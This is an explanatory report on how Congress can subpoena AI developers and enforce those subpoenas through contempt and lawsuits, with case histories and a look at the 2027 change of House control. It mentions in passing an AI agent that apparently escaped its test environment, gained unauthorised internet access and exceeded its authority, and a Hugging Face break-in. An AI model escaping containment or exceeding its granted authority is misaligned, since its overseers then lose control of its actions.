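An employee who contacts a committee without a subpoena is less protected. Courts often refuse to enforce an NDA that would hide wrongdoing from the authorities, but the employee might have to fight a lawsuit to establish that. Fear of losing money can be enough to keep people quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise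 the company. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, similarly warns that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements deters disclosures to Congress. A committee can help an employee who already wants to talk by issuing a "friendly" subpoena.

A subpoenaed employee may still lose their job. No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI staff, and most laws for private-sector workers protect reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing. An engineer who warned that a model might escape its test environment could be describing something dangerous but legal. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect such a person. Employees of federal contractors have somewhat broader protection, which can include reports to Congress of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety. That may help some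 staff at AI companies that sell to the government, but it is unclear how far it covers a company's other work.

Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would apply the same "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers. They could report a danger to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager, and could win reinstatement and double back pay if they suffered retaliation, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. In June 2026, with the bill still in committee, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

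In October three House members introduced an overlapping bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's office. None of these AI and FTC proposals appears to have become law by early December.

Sayidali and colleagues point out that California's own law, SB 53, protects safety disclosures only if they concern catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have fallen well short of that. Grassley's standard is better suited to early warnings, because an engineer who spots a flaw often can't know how much harm it will cause.

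### Narrowing a subpoena for unreleased models

Suppose the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wants to know whether Congress should require independent tests of AI models before release. The first draft of a subpoena orders OpenAI to produce "all internal records of unreleased models".

A court might not reject even a demand this broad. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld a demand for an organisation's "records, correspondence, and memoranda" on a specified subject, because a broad inquiry could justify a broad request and the committee could not know exactly which papers existed. But OpenAI's unreleased models are a broader subject than a single incident or question. The draft would cover weights, code, legal advice and perhaps millions of messages, most of them irrelevant to testing. OpenAI could reasonably call it oppressive and spend months negotiating.

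The chair could fix the draft in six steps.

| Change | What the subpoena now says | Objection it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose | The committee is considering mandatory testing and incident reporting | No legislative purpose |
| Name the models and dates | Models unreleased when OpenAI used them in cybersecurity tests from 1 May to 31 August 2026 | Too broad |
| Name the records | Final test reports, incident reports, logs of unauthorised internet access, and messages about whether to stop testing | Irrelevant or too burdensome |
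| Exclude what the committee does not need | No weights, training code, users' conversations or working attack instructions | Trade secrets, security and free speech |
| Provide for legal advice | OpenAI may withhold it if it lists each document's author, date and reason for withholding | Attorney-client privilege |
| Control access | Staff read the raw logs at a secure site and receive redacted copies of other records | Security and publication |

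The final version would probably survive a legal challenge, because it concerns a subject on which Congress can legislate and OpenAI could tell which records it had to find. The chair would have to concede only that the committee does not need trade secrets or legal advice now, not that it has no power to demand them.

A narrower subpoena would miss a similar escape in March, and the committee might not know to ask about one. The chair could add OpenAI's register of security incidents for the previous two years to the subpoena, if the company kept one. A subpoena for documents cannot normally make the company write a new list, so the committee might also need to question the person responsible for tracking incidents. If that person mentioned an escape in March, the chair could issue a second subpoena for records of it.

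## What happens when a witness defies a subpoena

A company that refuses a subpoena faces no automatic penalty. The committee must first persuade its full chamber to act. The House or Senate can then refer the witness to the Justice Department for prosecution (criminal contempt) or ask a court to order the witness to comply (civil enforcement). Each chamber can also arrest and hold a witness itself (inherent contempt), but neither has done so since the 1930s.

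The Congressional Research Service's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities* points out that the two usual ways to enforce a subpoena both depend on another branch of government. A committee can therefore follow every rule and still not get the testimony or documents it subpoenaed.

| Witness | Subpoena | Vote of the full chamber | Result | Time from subpoena to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
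| Carl Ferrer, chief executive of Backpage | 1 October 2015 | Senate, 96–0, 17 March 2016 | A court order, then more than a million pages of documents | 10 months to the order |
| Steve Bannon, former Trump adviser | 23 September 2021 | House, 229–202, 21 October 2021 | Conviction, but no testimony or documents | 10 months |
| Peter Navarro, former Trump adviser | 9 February 2022 | House, 220–203, 6 April 2022 | Conviction, but no testimony or documents | 19 months |
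| Ralph de la Torre, chief executive of Steward Health Care | 25 July 2024 | Senate, by unanimous consent, 25 September 2024 | No public sign of testimony | Unresolved after two years |
| Bill and Hillary Clinton | 5 August 2025 | None, because they settled first | Depositions in late February 2026 | Nearly 7 months |

### Criminal contempt

In 1857 Congress made it a crime to defy its subpoenas, and by the 1930s both chambers relied on prosecution as a chief means of enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Contempt of Congress*. Section 192 of Title 2, the part of federal law that covers Congress, applies to anyone who wilfully fails to appear or produce documents, or who appears but refuses to answer a relevant question. Section 194 sets out the steps for referring a case to a prosecutor.

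A committee starts by voting on a report that describes what it demanded and how the witness responded. The majority can normally approve the report without minority votes. The vote also serves as a last warning, so a witness who wants to settle has good reason to do so around then.

The report then goes to the full House or Senate, where party leaders can decline to bring it to a vote. In the Congress of 2023–24, House committees recommended contempt action against three people whose cases the House never took up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025). One was Hunter Biden, who agreed to a deposition shortly before the planned vote. In the Senate, opponents can also prolong the debate, so in practice a contempt resolution needs support from both parties.

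After a Senate committee's contempt vote on Anthony Fauci in August 2026, the chair, Rand Paul, said he did not "want to waste time" on a vote of the full Senate, according to Covington's *Fauci Contempt Vote Underscores Renewed Stakes of Congressional Testimony* (2026). But Section 194 bases a referral on the full chamber's approval, so a prosecutor who relied on the committee's vote alone would invite a legal challenge.

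Once the chamber approves, the Speaker or the Senate's presiding officer certifies the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia, a federal prosecutor. Certification is a formality. Section 194 describes the US attorney's "duty" to bring the case before a grand jury, which decides whether to indict, but the Justice Department has long maintained that it can decline.

The Justice Department often declines to prosecute people whom Congress holds in contempt. In June 2024 the House held Merrick Garland, then attorney general, in contempt for withholding recordings of an interview with President Biden. Two days later, the department announced that it would not prosecute him. Under Biden, it also declined to charge Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, two of the four Trump aides whom the House had referred over January 6. Both had at least negotiated with the committee investigating the attack,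 and Meadows had handed over thousands of messages.

A chamber's contempt vote has no direct legal consequence, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the witness faces little legal risk until prosecutors act. A conviction carries one month to one year in jail. The maximum fine for an individual is $100,000, according to Axios' *House Oversight holds Clintons in contempt of Congress in Epstein probe* (2026), and the general federal limit for a company convicted of this class of offence is $200,000. OpenAI could easily afford that fine, so the prospect of jail for its chief executive would be a stronger deterrent.

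A prosecution also punishes the refusal without making the witness hand over the records, so a committee that wants a developer's logs could still lack them after a conviction.

### Bannon and Navarro

The House January 6 Committee wanted to question Bannon and Navarro about efforts to overturn the 2020 election. Both claimed executive privilege, a president's right to keep certain advice confidential, although both had left the government before the committee subpoenaed them.

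Bannon's case moved about as fast as a contempt case can. He missed his deposition on 14 October 2021. The committee approved its contempt report on 19 October, and the House voted two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Subpoena Disputes in the January 6 Investigation* (2021). A grand jury indicted him on 12 November. The following July, a jury convicted him after less than three hours' deliberation, according to NPR's *Both sides now?* (2026). The judge sentenced him to four months in prison and a $6,500 fine. But he stayed free during his appeal and did not enter prison until July 2024, 18 months after the committee ceased to exist.

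Navarro made even less effort to cooperate. Judge Millett (2026) recounted in *United States of America v. Peter K. Navarro* that the committee's lawyer emailed him to ask whether he would accept a subpoena and had a lawyer. Navarro replied three minutes later, before seeing the subpoena: "Yes. No counsel. Executive privilege." The committee offered to reschedule his deposition and to hear his privilege claims question by question. He pasted his earlier answer into another email and did not attend. A jury convicted him on two counts, one for failing to produce documents and one for failing to appear at the deposition, and he finished a four-month sentence in July 2024.

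A company would probably handle the correspondence better than Navarro did. DLA Piper's *Congressional subpoenas* (2026), a law firm's note on the Navarro ruling, advises recipients that how they identify objections and deal with the committee may affect a later contempt case. A developer that objects to releasing attack instructions should still hand over the undisputed emails and send its witness. If it ignores the whole subpoena because part of it is objectionable, it gives prosecutors an easy case.

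Since President Trump returned to office in 2025, the Justice Department has been trying to undo both convictions. It had stopped defending Navarro's conviction by the time the federal appeals court in Washington heard his case in December 2025. On 9 February 2026, it asked the trial court to dismiss Bannon's case "in the interests of justice", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Moves to Void Bannon’s Contempt of Congress Conviction* (2026).

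On 6 April the Supreme Court threw out the appeals court ruling that had upheld Bannon's conviction, and Fortune (2026) reported that the case would probably be dismissed. But Carl Nichols, the trial judge, pointed out that the Supreme Court had vacated the appeals court's judgment, not his, according to Law & Crime. In August he refused to dismiss the case because prosecutors had not adequately explained why he should.

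The department tried again on 5 November. It argued that it was inappropriate to pursue a former presidential adviser who believed executive privilege protected him, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ moves to wipe out MAGA ally's contempt conviction* (2026). It also cited the administration's "enforcement priorities". Bannon's lawyers did not object, so neither side was defending the jury's verdict. Bruce Searby, a former prosecutor, told NPR that the judge should not accept the department's arguments at face value and could have an outside lawyer examine them.

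The appeals court upheld Navarro's conviction for contempt of Congress on 21 July 2026, and no judge on the full court asked for a vote on rehearing the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court denies Peter Navarro bid to rehear contempt challenge*. In October he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, as Deese (2026) reported in *Peter Navarro asks Supreme Court to review contempt-of-Congress conviction*.

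On 8 December Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, asked the trial judge to dismiss the case, writing that the government had "unconditionally abandoned the prosecution". Navarro objected because he wanted the Supreme Court to hear his appeal, according to Raw Story's *Convicted Trump adviser faces off against Jeanine Pirro over Supreme Court 'gamble'* (2026). The department also plans to ask the Supreme Court to erase the appeals court's ruling. As of that date, neither trial judge appears to have thrown out a conviction.

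Navarro's objection matters to companies. He could not tell the jury that he had honestly but mistakenly believed he did not have to comply, because the appeals court has long rejected that defence. If the Supreme Court took his case and disagreed, an executive who relied on a lawyer's wrong advice about privilege might also escape conviction. Bloomberg Government noted that dismissing Bannon's case could stop the Court from weakening the contempt law in this way. The department's effort to clear two of the president's allies may therefore keep the law usable against other people.

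### The Clintons

The Clintons' lawyers spent months negotiating over the subpoenas House Oversight issued in its Epstein inquiry, and in January 2026 both Clintons missed their depositions. On 21 January the full committee voted 34–8 to recommend contempt for Bill Clinton and 28–15 for Hillary Clinton, according to The Washington Times (2026). Several Democrats voted with the Republicans.

The House Rules Committee, which prepares measures for the floor, scheduled the resolutions for 2 February. The Clintons had resisted for more than five months, but within two weeks of the earlier committee vote on contempt they agreed to testify, and the House dropped its own vote. Committee members deposed them in Chappaqua, New York, on 26 and 27 February.

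The threat was credible partly because the Clintons' opponents controlled both the House and the Justice Department. In August 2025, James Comer, the committee's chair, had said that the possibility of contempt "with a Republican attorney general" would make the Clintons' lawyers think long and hard, as quoted in Syracuse Law Review's *House Oversight Chair Threatens Clintons with Contempt in Epstein Subpoena Feud*. Bannon could not have counted on Biden's attorney general to protect him either. A witness with allies at the Justice Department would have much less reason to settle.

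### Civil enforcement

A 1978 law, Section 1365 of Title 28, lets the Senate enforce subpoenas without a prosecutor by asking the federal district court in Washington to order a witness to comply. The committee recommends a lawsuit, the full Senate approves it, and the Senate's own lawyers file it. If the judge upholds the subpoena and the witness disobeys the order, the judge can fine or jail the witness until they comply. The law covers companies and their executives, but not federal officials acting in their official capacity.

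The Senate used its contempt power against Backpage, a classified-advertising website that senators accused of facilitating child sex trafficking. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for documents about how the company screened advertisements. One of the investigation's leaders told the Senate that Backpage claimed First Amendment protection and refused even to look for the documents (Congressional Record, 2016). The parent committee voted 15–0 on 10 February 2016 to pursue contempt proceedings against Ferrer, according to *Chairman Johnson Statement on Senate Holding Backpage.com in Contempt*, from Senator Johnson's office. The full Senate followed in March with a 96–0 vote, which Reuters reported as the first such contempt vote in more than two decades.

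A federal judge ordered Ferrer to comply on 5 August, less than five months after the Senate's vote. The Supreme Court refused to delay the order in September, and Backpage started handing over the disputed records. In January 2017, the subcommittee reported that the company had deleted words suggesting that children were for sale and then published the advertisements anyway.

Ferrer came to the subcommittee's hearing that month but refused to answer questions, citing the Fifth Amendment. By then the senators didn't need his testimony, because they had the company's internal emails.

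The House has no equivalent of Section 1365, so it must authorise its own lawsuit, either by a vote of the whole House or, under its recent practice, through the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group. The group consists of the Speaker and four other party leaders, with three members from the majority party and two from the minority. The House then has to persuade a judge that it has a right to sue.

A dispute over whether the House could sue to enforce a subpoena helped delay its case against Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, for two years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed him in April 2019 and sued in August. A panel of appeals judges ruled in 2020 that the House could not sue without a law allowing it to, but the full court set that ruling aside. McGahn gave a private interview in June 2021 after a new administration negotiated a settlement, and the courts never resolved the dispute.

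The House should have an easier time enforcing a subpoena against a company, because a judge would not have to settle a dispute between Congress and the president. But the developer's lawyers could still argue that the House needs a statute authorizing it to sue, and they could appeal if they lost. The Senate already has such a statute, so a Senate subpoena is the stronger threat to a company that intends to fight.

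### Steward Health Care

De la Torre's case is the closest recent parallel to an AI chief executive not turning up. His hospital company, Steward, had gone bankrupt, and senators wanted to ask about the money he had made from the company. He had turned down several invitations, including one to a hearing in Boston in April 2024, according to *Senator Markey Statement on HELP Committee's Unanimous Vote* (2024). The Senate health committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, voted on 25 July to subpoena him.

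De la Torre missed the hearing on 12 September. A week later the committee adopted one resolution for a civil lawsuit and another for criminal contempt (Fortune, 2024). The full Senate approved the criminal resolution without objection on 25 September. It was the first such resolution the Senate had passed in more than 50 years, according to *Senate’s first passage of criminal contempt resolution in more than 50 years* (Office of Senator Markey, 2024).

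The Senate's speed and unity did not stop the Steward Health CEO from suing the committee on 30 September, as LeBlanc (2024) reported in *Steward Health CEO sues over Senate resolution holding him in contempt*. He also left his job. The Congressional Research Service records that the Senate also began a civil action to compel his testimony, but there is no public sign that a court enforced the subpoena or that he was prosecuted for contempt.

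On 31 July 2026 an appeals court ruled in De la Torre's lawsuit that witnesses can use the Fifth Amendment in a congressional investigation but must still appear, according to Crowell & Moring. The ruling will help committees deal with executives who refuse to appear. But it came two years after the subpoena and didn't guarantee that senators would learn more about Steward, because De la Torre could appear and refuse to answer.

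The Senate had more success with Backpage mainly because it was after company documents, which Backpage could not withhold under the Fifth Amendment.

### Inherent contempt

Each chamber can also enforce a subpoena itself. Its members vote to have the witness arrested, and the sergeant at arms, the chamber's chief security officer, brings the witness before them. The chamber can then hold the witness until they comply. The witness can ask a federal judge for release, and the House cannot hold anyone after its session ends.

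The Senate last detained someone for contempt on its own authority in the 1930s. It was investigating airmail contracts when William MacCracken, an airline lawyer, let clients remove papers that senators had subpoenaed. The Senate sentenced him to ten days in jail. In *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld its power to punish him, even though punishing him could no longer prevent the papers' removal.

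Each chamber still has the power to arrest a witness who defies a subpoena, but would struggle to use it today. Neither has a proper jail, and few members would want to publicly defend having their security officers arrest a technology executive. Some members have proposed fines instead. In July 2024 the House voted 210 to 204 against a resolution to fine Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce such a fine.

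An AI company can reasonably treat inherent contempt as a remote risk. It still appeals to Congress in theory because neither the president nor a prosecutor can stop it, and a House majority with no other options left might at least threaten it.

### The administration's choice

From 3 January 2027, Democrats will decide whom to subpoena, but prosecuting anyone who refuses to comply will be up to Trump's Justice Department. The department will probably be slow to prosecute. Pirro is trying to erase convictions for defying a committee that Democrats led, and Robert Garcia, expected to chair House Oversight, has already told Trump's allies to "lawyer up".

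A developer on good terms with the administration could therefore refuse a House subpoena without much immediate fear of prosecution. Refusing would still be risky, because prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge. An executive who defied a subpoena in February 2027 could be indicted until February 2032, more than three years after the next president takes office. A presidential pardon would remove that risk, but it would also invite public suspicion that the company was hiding something.

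The administration's goodwill may not last that long either. The president's allies at the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic their demand for documents only fifteen days after its chief executive had lunch at the White House.

A developer on bad terms with the administration is in a worse position, since both a Democratic committee and a Republican prosecutor might want to make an example of it. The Justice Department could indict its chief executive within weeks of a House vote and correctly say that Congress had asked for the prosecution. Such a developer should settle early, even if it has a reasonable legal objection.

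Two companies could therefore refuse the same subpoena for the same reason and face very different consequences. This is a serious defect in criminal contempt, and judges can do little to correct it because they give prosecutors wide freedom to drop cases and cannot order them to bring one. Civil enforcement is fairer in this respect because a judge decides whether the subpoena is valid, regardless of the company's ties to the White House.

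### A refusal in February 2027

Suppose a House committee chair subpoenas an AI developer and its chief executive on 1 February 2027. The company has until 16 February to hand over logs and internal messages about a model's escape from a test environment, and the chief executive must appear for a deposition on 22 February. Navarro had about as long to comply with his subpoena. The company's lawyers reply that the demand is too broad. The company produces nothing, and the chief executive does not attend the deposition.

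The faster and slower times for the criminal stages below are based on the Bannon and Navarro cases, and apply only if prosecutors want to act. For a lawsuit, the faster dates are based on the Backpage case and the slower date on the McGahn case.

| Stage | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Committee votes for contempt | Around 1 March 2027 | Around 20 March 2027 |
| Full House votes and the Speaker certifies the case | Early March 2027 | End of March 2027 |
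| Grand jury indicts the chief executive | Late March 2027 | Late May 2027 |
| Jury reaches a verdict | December 2027 | August 2028 |
| Prison sentence begins | June 2028 | August 2030 |
| Judge orders the company to comply, if the House sues | Late July 2027 | No final order |
| Company starts producing records, or its executive testifies, because of the lawsuit | September 2027 | March 2029 |

The faster lawsuit dates are optimistic for a House subpoena because they are based on Backpage, a Senate case brought under a statute that does not cover the House. A House case would more likely produce an order in late 2027 and an appeal lasting through much of 2028. The slower lawsuit date falls after the Congress that issued the subpoena has ended and a new president has taken office.

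The developer could also postpone the step in the first row of the table by partly cooperating. If it sent a batch of harmless documents every few weeks and kept discussing the rest, the committee would find it harder to show a clear refusal. The committee vote on the Clintons came five and a half months after their subpoenas, and the same delay in this example would put the vote in mid-July 2027.

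If the Justice Department declined to prosecute, the committee would probably know within weeks, but the department took about six months to decide on Meadows. The chair should therefore ask the House to authorise a lawsuit at the same time as the contempt referral, instead of waiting for prosecutors to decide.

A settlement would be quicker than either route. If the developer gave in within two weeks of the committee's vote, as the Clintons did, its chief executive could testify in April 2027, and the committee could insist on receiving the logs first.

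## What changes when control of Congress passes in January 2027

Democrats will hold at least 260 of the 435 House seats when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Republicans have won 173 (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026). Louisiana votes on the last two in runoff elections on 12 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). No party has won a House majority this large since 1990 (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). In the Senate, Chuck Schumer claims a "56-seat majority", which includes independents who sit with the Democrats (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026).

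These margins matter most if an AI company refuses a subpoena. A contempt resolution could pass a full House without any Republican votes even if 42 Democrats opposed it. In the Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to end debate on one.

### From the old Congress to the new one

The current House and its committees end at noon on 3 January. The committees' subpoenas expire, and their unfinished inquiries stop unless the new House resumes them.

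In 2008, a trial judge ordered Harriet Miers, a former White House lawyer, to appear before the House Judiciary Committee, which had subpoenaed her over the firing of federal prosecutors. That October, an appeals court paused the order because the House's term would end in January, before the courts could finish the case. The new House voted to continue the committee's lawsuit, the two sides settled in March 2009, and Miers gave a private interview that June.

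The evidence a committee has collected remains available after control changes because its records belong to the House. Democrats can therefore build on the December interviews with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Tim Teter. But the new House would have to vote to re-create the select committee on China, which helped arrange the interviews.

The Senate never ends this way, because only about a third of its seats are up for election at a time. In *McGrain v. Daugherty*, the Supreme Court called the Senate a "continuing body" and ruled on its demand for a banker's testimony, even though the Congress that made the demand had ended. The 1978 law on Senate lawsuits also lets a case continue into the next Congress if the Senate or the committee certifies to the court that it still wants the evidence.

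A Senate subpoena therefore has a better chance than a House one of surviving the handover. It is less clear what happens to a subpoena that has not reached a court, and a new chair could withdraw it anyway. A chair who still wanted the evidence would be wise to reissue it. Bills that have not passed by 3 January, including those on AI liability and whistleblowers, expire in both chambers.

House committees cannot issue new subpoenas on the first day. The House must first elect a Speaker and adopt its rules, which would have to renew the committee chairs' power to order depositions. Democrats then settle who will chair each committee, and the House elects the committees' members. Each committee then meets to adopt its own rules, including any that let the chair issue subpoenas alone. The House can pass a special order to let a chair act sooner, as it did in 2025 for a subpoena to Merrick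 Garland.

Jim Jordan's first weeks as House Judiciary chair give a rough idea of how soon subpoenas could follow a change of control. On 14 December 2022, while still in the minority, he wrote to five technology companies for records of their contacts with the government over online content. Republicans took over the House in January, and Jordan subpoenaed all five companies on 15 February 2023. At the same pace, an incoming Democratic chair who wrote to OpenAI in mid-December 2026 could issue a subpoena in mid-February 2027. The House may get started faster under Hakeem Jeffries than it did in 2023, when it took 15 ballots to elect Kevin McCarthy Speaker.

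Two days after the election, Morrison Foerster reminded its clients that incoming chairs can already send letters and requests to preserve documents, and advised that "declining to engage is rarely a sound strategy". A letter from a future chair this December has no more legal force than Greg Casar's had in August, but a company that ignores it may face a subpoena within about ten weeks.

Senate committees can act without new rules, but Democrats need the Senate to pass a resolution assigning committee seats. Until it does, the old chairs can stay in place. In 2021 Democrats took control of the Senate on 20 January, but Republicans chaired its committees until 3 February. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, had delayed the resolution by demanding a promise to keep the filibuster, the practice of prolonging debate, which generally takes sixty votes to end.

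A similar delay is less likely this time because Republicans have less reason to hold up the committees to protect the filibuster. According to Stanton, Schumer kept his post by beating Chris Van Hollen, who had proposed changing the filibuster.

### What the Republican minority keeps

House Republicans will have the limited minority rights that Democrats have now. If the current rules continue, Republicans will not be able to block a subpoena from any of the committee chairs most likely to question AI developers.

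Surprise motions will also be harder to win. If Democrats keep the House Oversight Committee at 47 members and match the balance of the whole House, they will have about 28 seats to the Republicans' 19, a wider gap than today's. To win, Republicans would need many more Democrats to be absent or vote with them.

Senate Republicans will have more power to block subpoenas, because several committees require either the ranking member's agreement or a vote to issue one. Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce and blocked the incident-reporting bill in September, will probably become its ranking member. If Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, becomes chair and wants to subpoena OpenAI, Cruz could object and force a vote. His Republican colleagues could then probably prevent that vote by not attending.

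Democrats could try to change these rules when the committees organise. But they would give up a protection they will want when they next lose the Senate, and a dispute over new rules could take months, as it did at Commerce in 2025.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations may be a better route. Its senior Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, asked OpenAI in September whether it had limited what outside investigators could see. If he becomes chair and the rules stay the same, he could subpoena OpenAI's records without Republican consent, but he would still need the ranking member's approval to open a full investigation.

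### What incoming chairs have said they will ask

In October 2026, Zoe Lofgren and other senior Democrats on House committees wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. They asked the companies to describe their security practices and report cases where AI tools had acted in ways their designers did not intend, according to the Reuters story *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026).

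This is the closest thing to a concrete plan for questioning AI developers about safety. It resembles Casar's August question about how often models had exceeded their authority, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer. But this time, several of the people asking expect to have subpoena power within weeks. If the companies again don't give the number, a chair could subpoena their incident records.

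Lofgren, who wants to chair House Science, has otherwise spoken about AI only in general terms. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026) quotes her as promising "first and foremost" to stop President Trump's "politicization of science". She also called for "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

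Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair House Oversight, would have the subpoena power that is easiest to use against an AI developer. In June he previewed investigations of the Trump family's businesses and of cuts to the federal workforce, while Democrats promised hearings on Jeffrey Epstein from the first day, according to *Democrats Vow 'Day One' Epstein Hearings if They Flip House* (Neukam, 2026). In November he demanded answers about President Trump's role in Huang's return to Nvidia.

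| Committee | Senior Democrat | Plans that bear on AI companies | How firm? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Science | Zoe Lofgren | Security practices and unintended behaviour at five developers | Letter already sent; no hearing announced | AsiaOne |
| House Oversight | Robert Garcia | President Trump's part in Huang's reinstatement | A call for answers about Nvidia; nothing on model safety | Hendrix and Jackson |
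| House Judiciary | Jamie Raskin | None specific to AI | Still choosing priorities for hearings | Morrison Foerster |
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone | None announced by Pallone; committee member Lori Trahan plans bills on testing and liability | Bills planned; no hearing announced | AsiaOne |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | None announced | Law firm expects AI hearings | Morrison Foerster |
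| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | Nvidia's compliance with export controls | A clear demand for answers; nothing on model safety | Hendrix and Jackson |

Democratic leaders have been much more definite about investigating Nvidia than about investigating OpenAI or Anthropic. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into the chipmaker and the Commerce Department, according to Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of lawmakers' plans. Schumer said Democrats would use their "full power" to investigate any wrongdoing by the administration or by Huang and other Nvidia executives. Neither leader seems to have made a comparable promise about the Hugging Face break-in.

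One explanation is that the Nvidia affair combines two things Democrats are eager to investigate, a possible breach of export law and the president's involvement in a private company. Congress may learn more about the risks of frontier AI from investigating the break-in, but doing so would give Democrats fewer opportunities to attack the administration.

### The August request and Hawley's inquiry

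Casar publicly renewed his call for AI executives to testify under oath in the week of the election, AsiaOne reported. No formal request from the August signatories to the incoming chairs appears to be public.

Casar should find it easier to get the hearing now that he can ask Democrats. Garcia could subpoena Sam Altman without a committee vote once House Oversight has adopted its rules, if they are like the current ones. If Delia Ramirez, who led the August letter with Casar, becomes chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, she could call a hearing herself but could not issue a subpoena alone.

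House Democrats have also made requests that no subpoena could enforce. In late October, twenty of them asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's models paused until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). A committee could demand OpenAI's records on the safety researchers it had fired, or question Altman about the pause. It could not order him to rehire anyone or keep a model switched off, because a subpoena can compel only evidence.

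Josh Hawley will lose his subcommittee chair when Democrats take over the Senate's committees, and he has not said publicly how he would continue his inquiry. He appears never to have issued a subpoena, so none will lapse. His letter to OpenAI has little legal force now, and that will not change in January. OpenAI's answers to his 16 questions, due on 1 October, do not appear to be public.

Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, could take over the inquiry if he becomes chair. Under the current rules, he would then need the ranking member's approval to issue a subpoena, and the ranking member might be Hawley. Hawley would have difficulty explaining why he opposed a subpoena for records he had requested himself.

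Kim has already called for sworn testimony from Huang, but has not announced a plan to seek it from Altman. The full committee could also reorganise its subcommittees. Its senior Democrat, Gary Peters, is retiring, so his successor will help decide whether an AI inquiry continues under a subcommittee on disaster management.

With Kim's approval, Hawley could still subpoena OpenAI's records in the few weeks left this year. Because the Senate is a continuing body, he could argue that the subpoena remained valid in January. Even if a new chair later replaced it, OpenAI would have had early notice of which records to keep.

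### Competition for the committees' time

Committees have a limited number of investigators and hearing days, and House Democrats have already promised to use many of them to investigate the Trump administration. On 3 December, Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries announced a task force, led by Joe Neguse, to coordinate the committees' corruption investigations. His *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force on Corruption* (2026) describes the "largest-ever coordinated Congressional effort" of its kind and does not mention AI. Gregory Meeks, who is in line to chair House Foreign Affairs, has promised to investigate the Iran war, according to Morrison Foerster.

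AI companies could still receive many subpoenas. The law firm expects investigations into government contracts, corporate donations to projects aligned with the president, and the effect of data centres on energy prices. OpenAI might therefore spend months producing records about its dealings with the White House without being asked why it resumed testing after an agent had escaped. The number of subpoenas sent to AI companies will be a poor measure of how closely the new Congress examines model safety.

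Democrats also disagree about what they want from an AI inquiry. Trahan wants independent experts to evaluate leading models, while Schumer's stated priority is protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI regulator, and Bernie Sanders wants a pause in development. Each aim requires different witnesses. An electricity executive could testify about energy costs for Schumer, but only someone at OpenAI could explain how the company responded to the warnings about its agents.

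The large House majority may make it harder for one group to insist on the hearing it wants. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups of members can have a lot of influence when a majority is narrow. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, but Jeffries can lose 42 votes and still win, so a few progressives would have less influence by threatening to withhold their votes than they would in a closely divided House.

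Many Democrats would rather start with legislation. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 107 of them asked for votes on AI safeguards. The Democrats' plans for early 2027 include bills on testing, liability and energy costs.

President Trump could veto those bills. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats are currently 30 short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the odds of legislation were still "much higher than people anticipate". He thought a crisis could change enough minds, or Democrats could add AI rules to bills that Congress must pass each year. Morrison Foerster considers comprehensive legislation unlikely and expects committees to concentrate on hearings and requests for information.

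The law firm's forecast seems more plausible for the first few months, because the president cannot veto a hearing or a subpoena. A focus on bills will still affect those hearings. A committee that wants advice on a testing law may invite a company's policy staff and not put them under oath. It would need a separate investigative hearing to establish what executives knew about the break-ins.

AI companies and their executives have also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group that favours lighter regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Members who benefited from this money have an obvious reason to treat the donors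 leniently, but there is no clear evidence that the money has changed any committee's plans.

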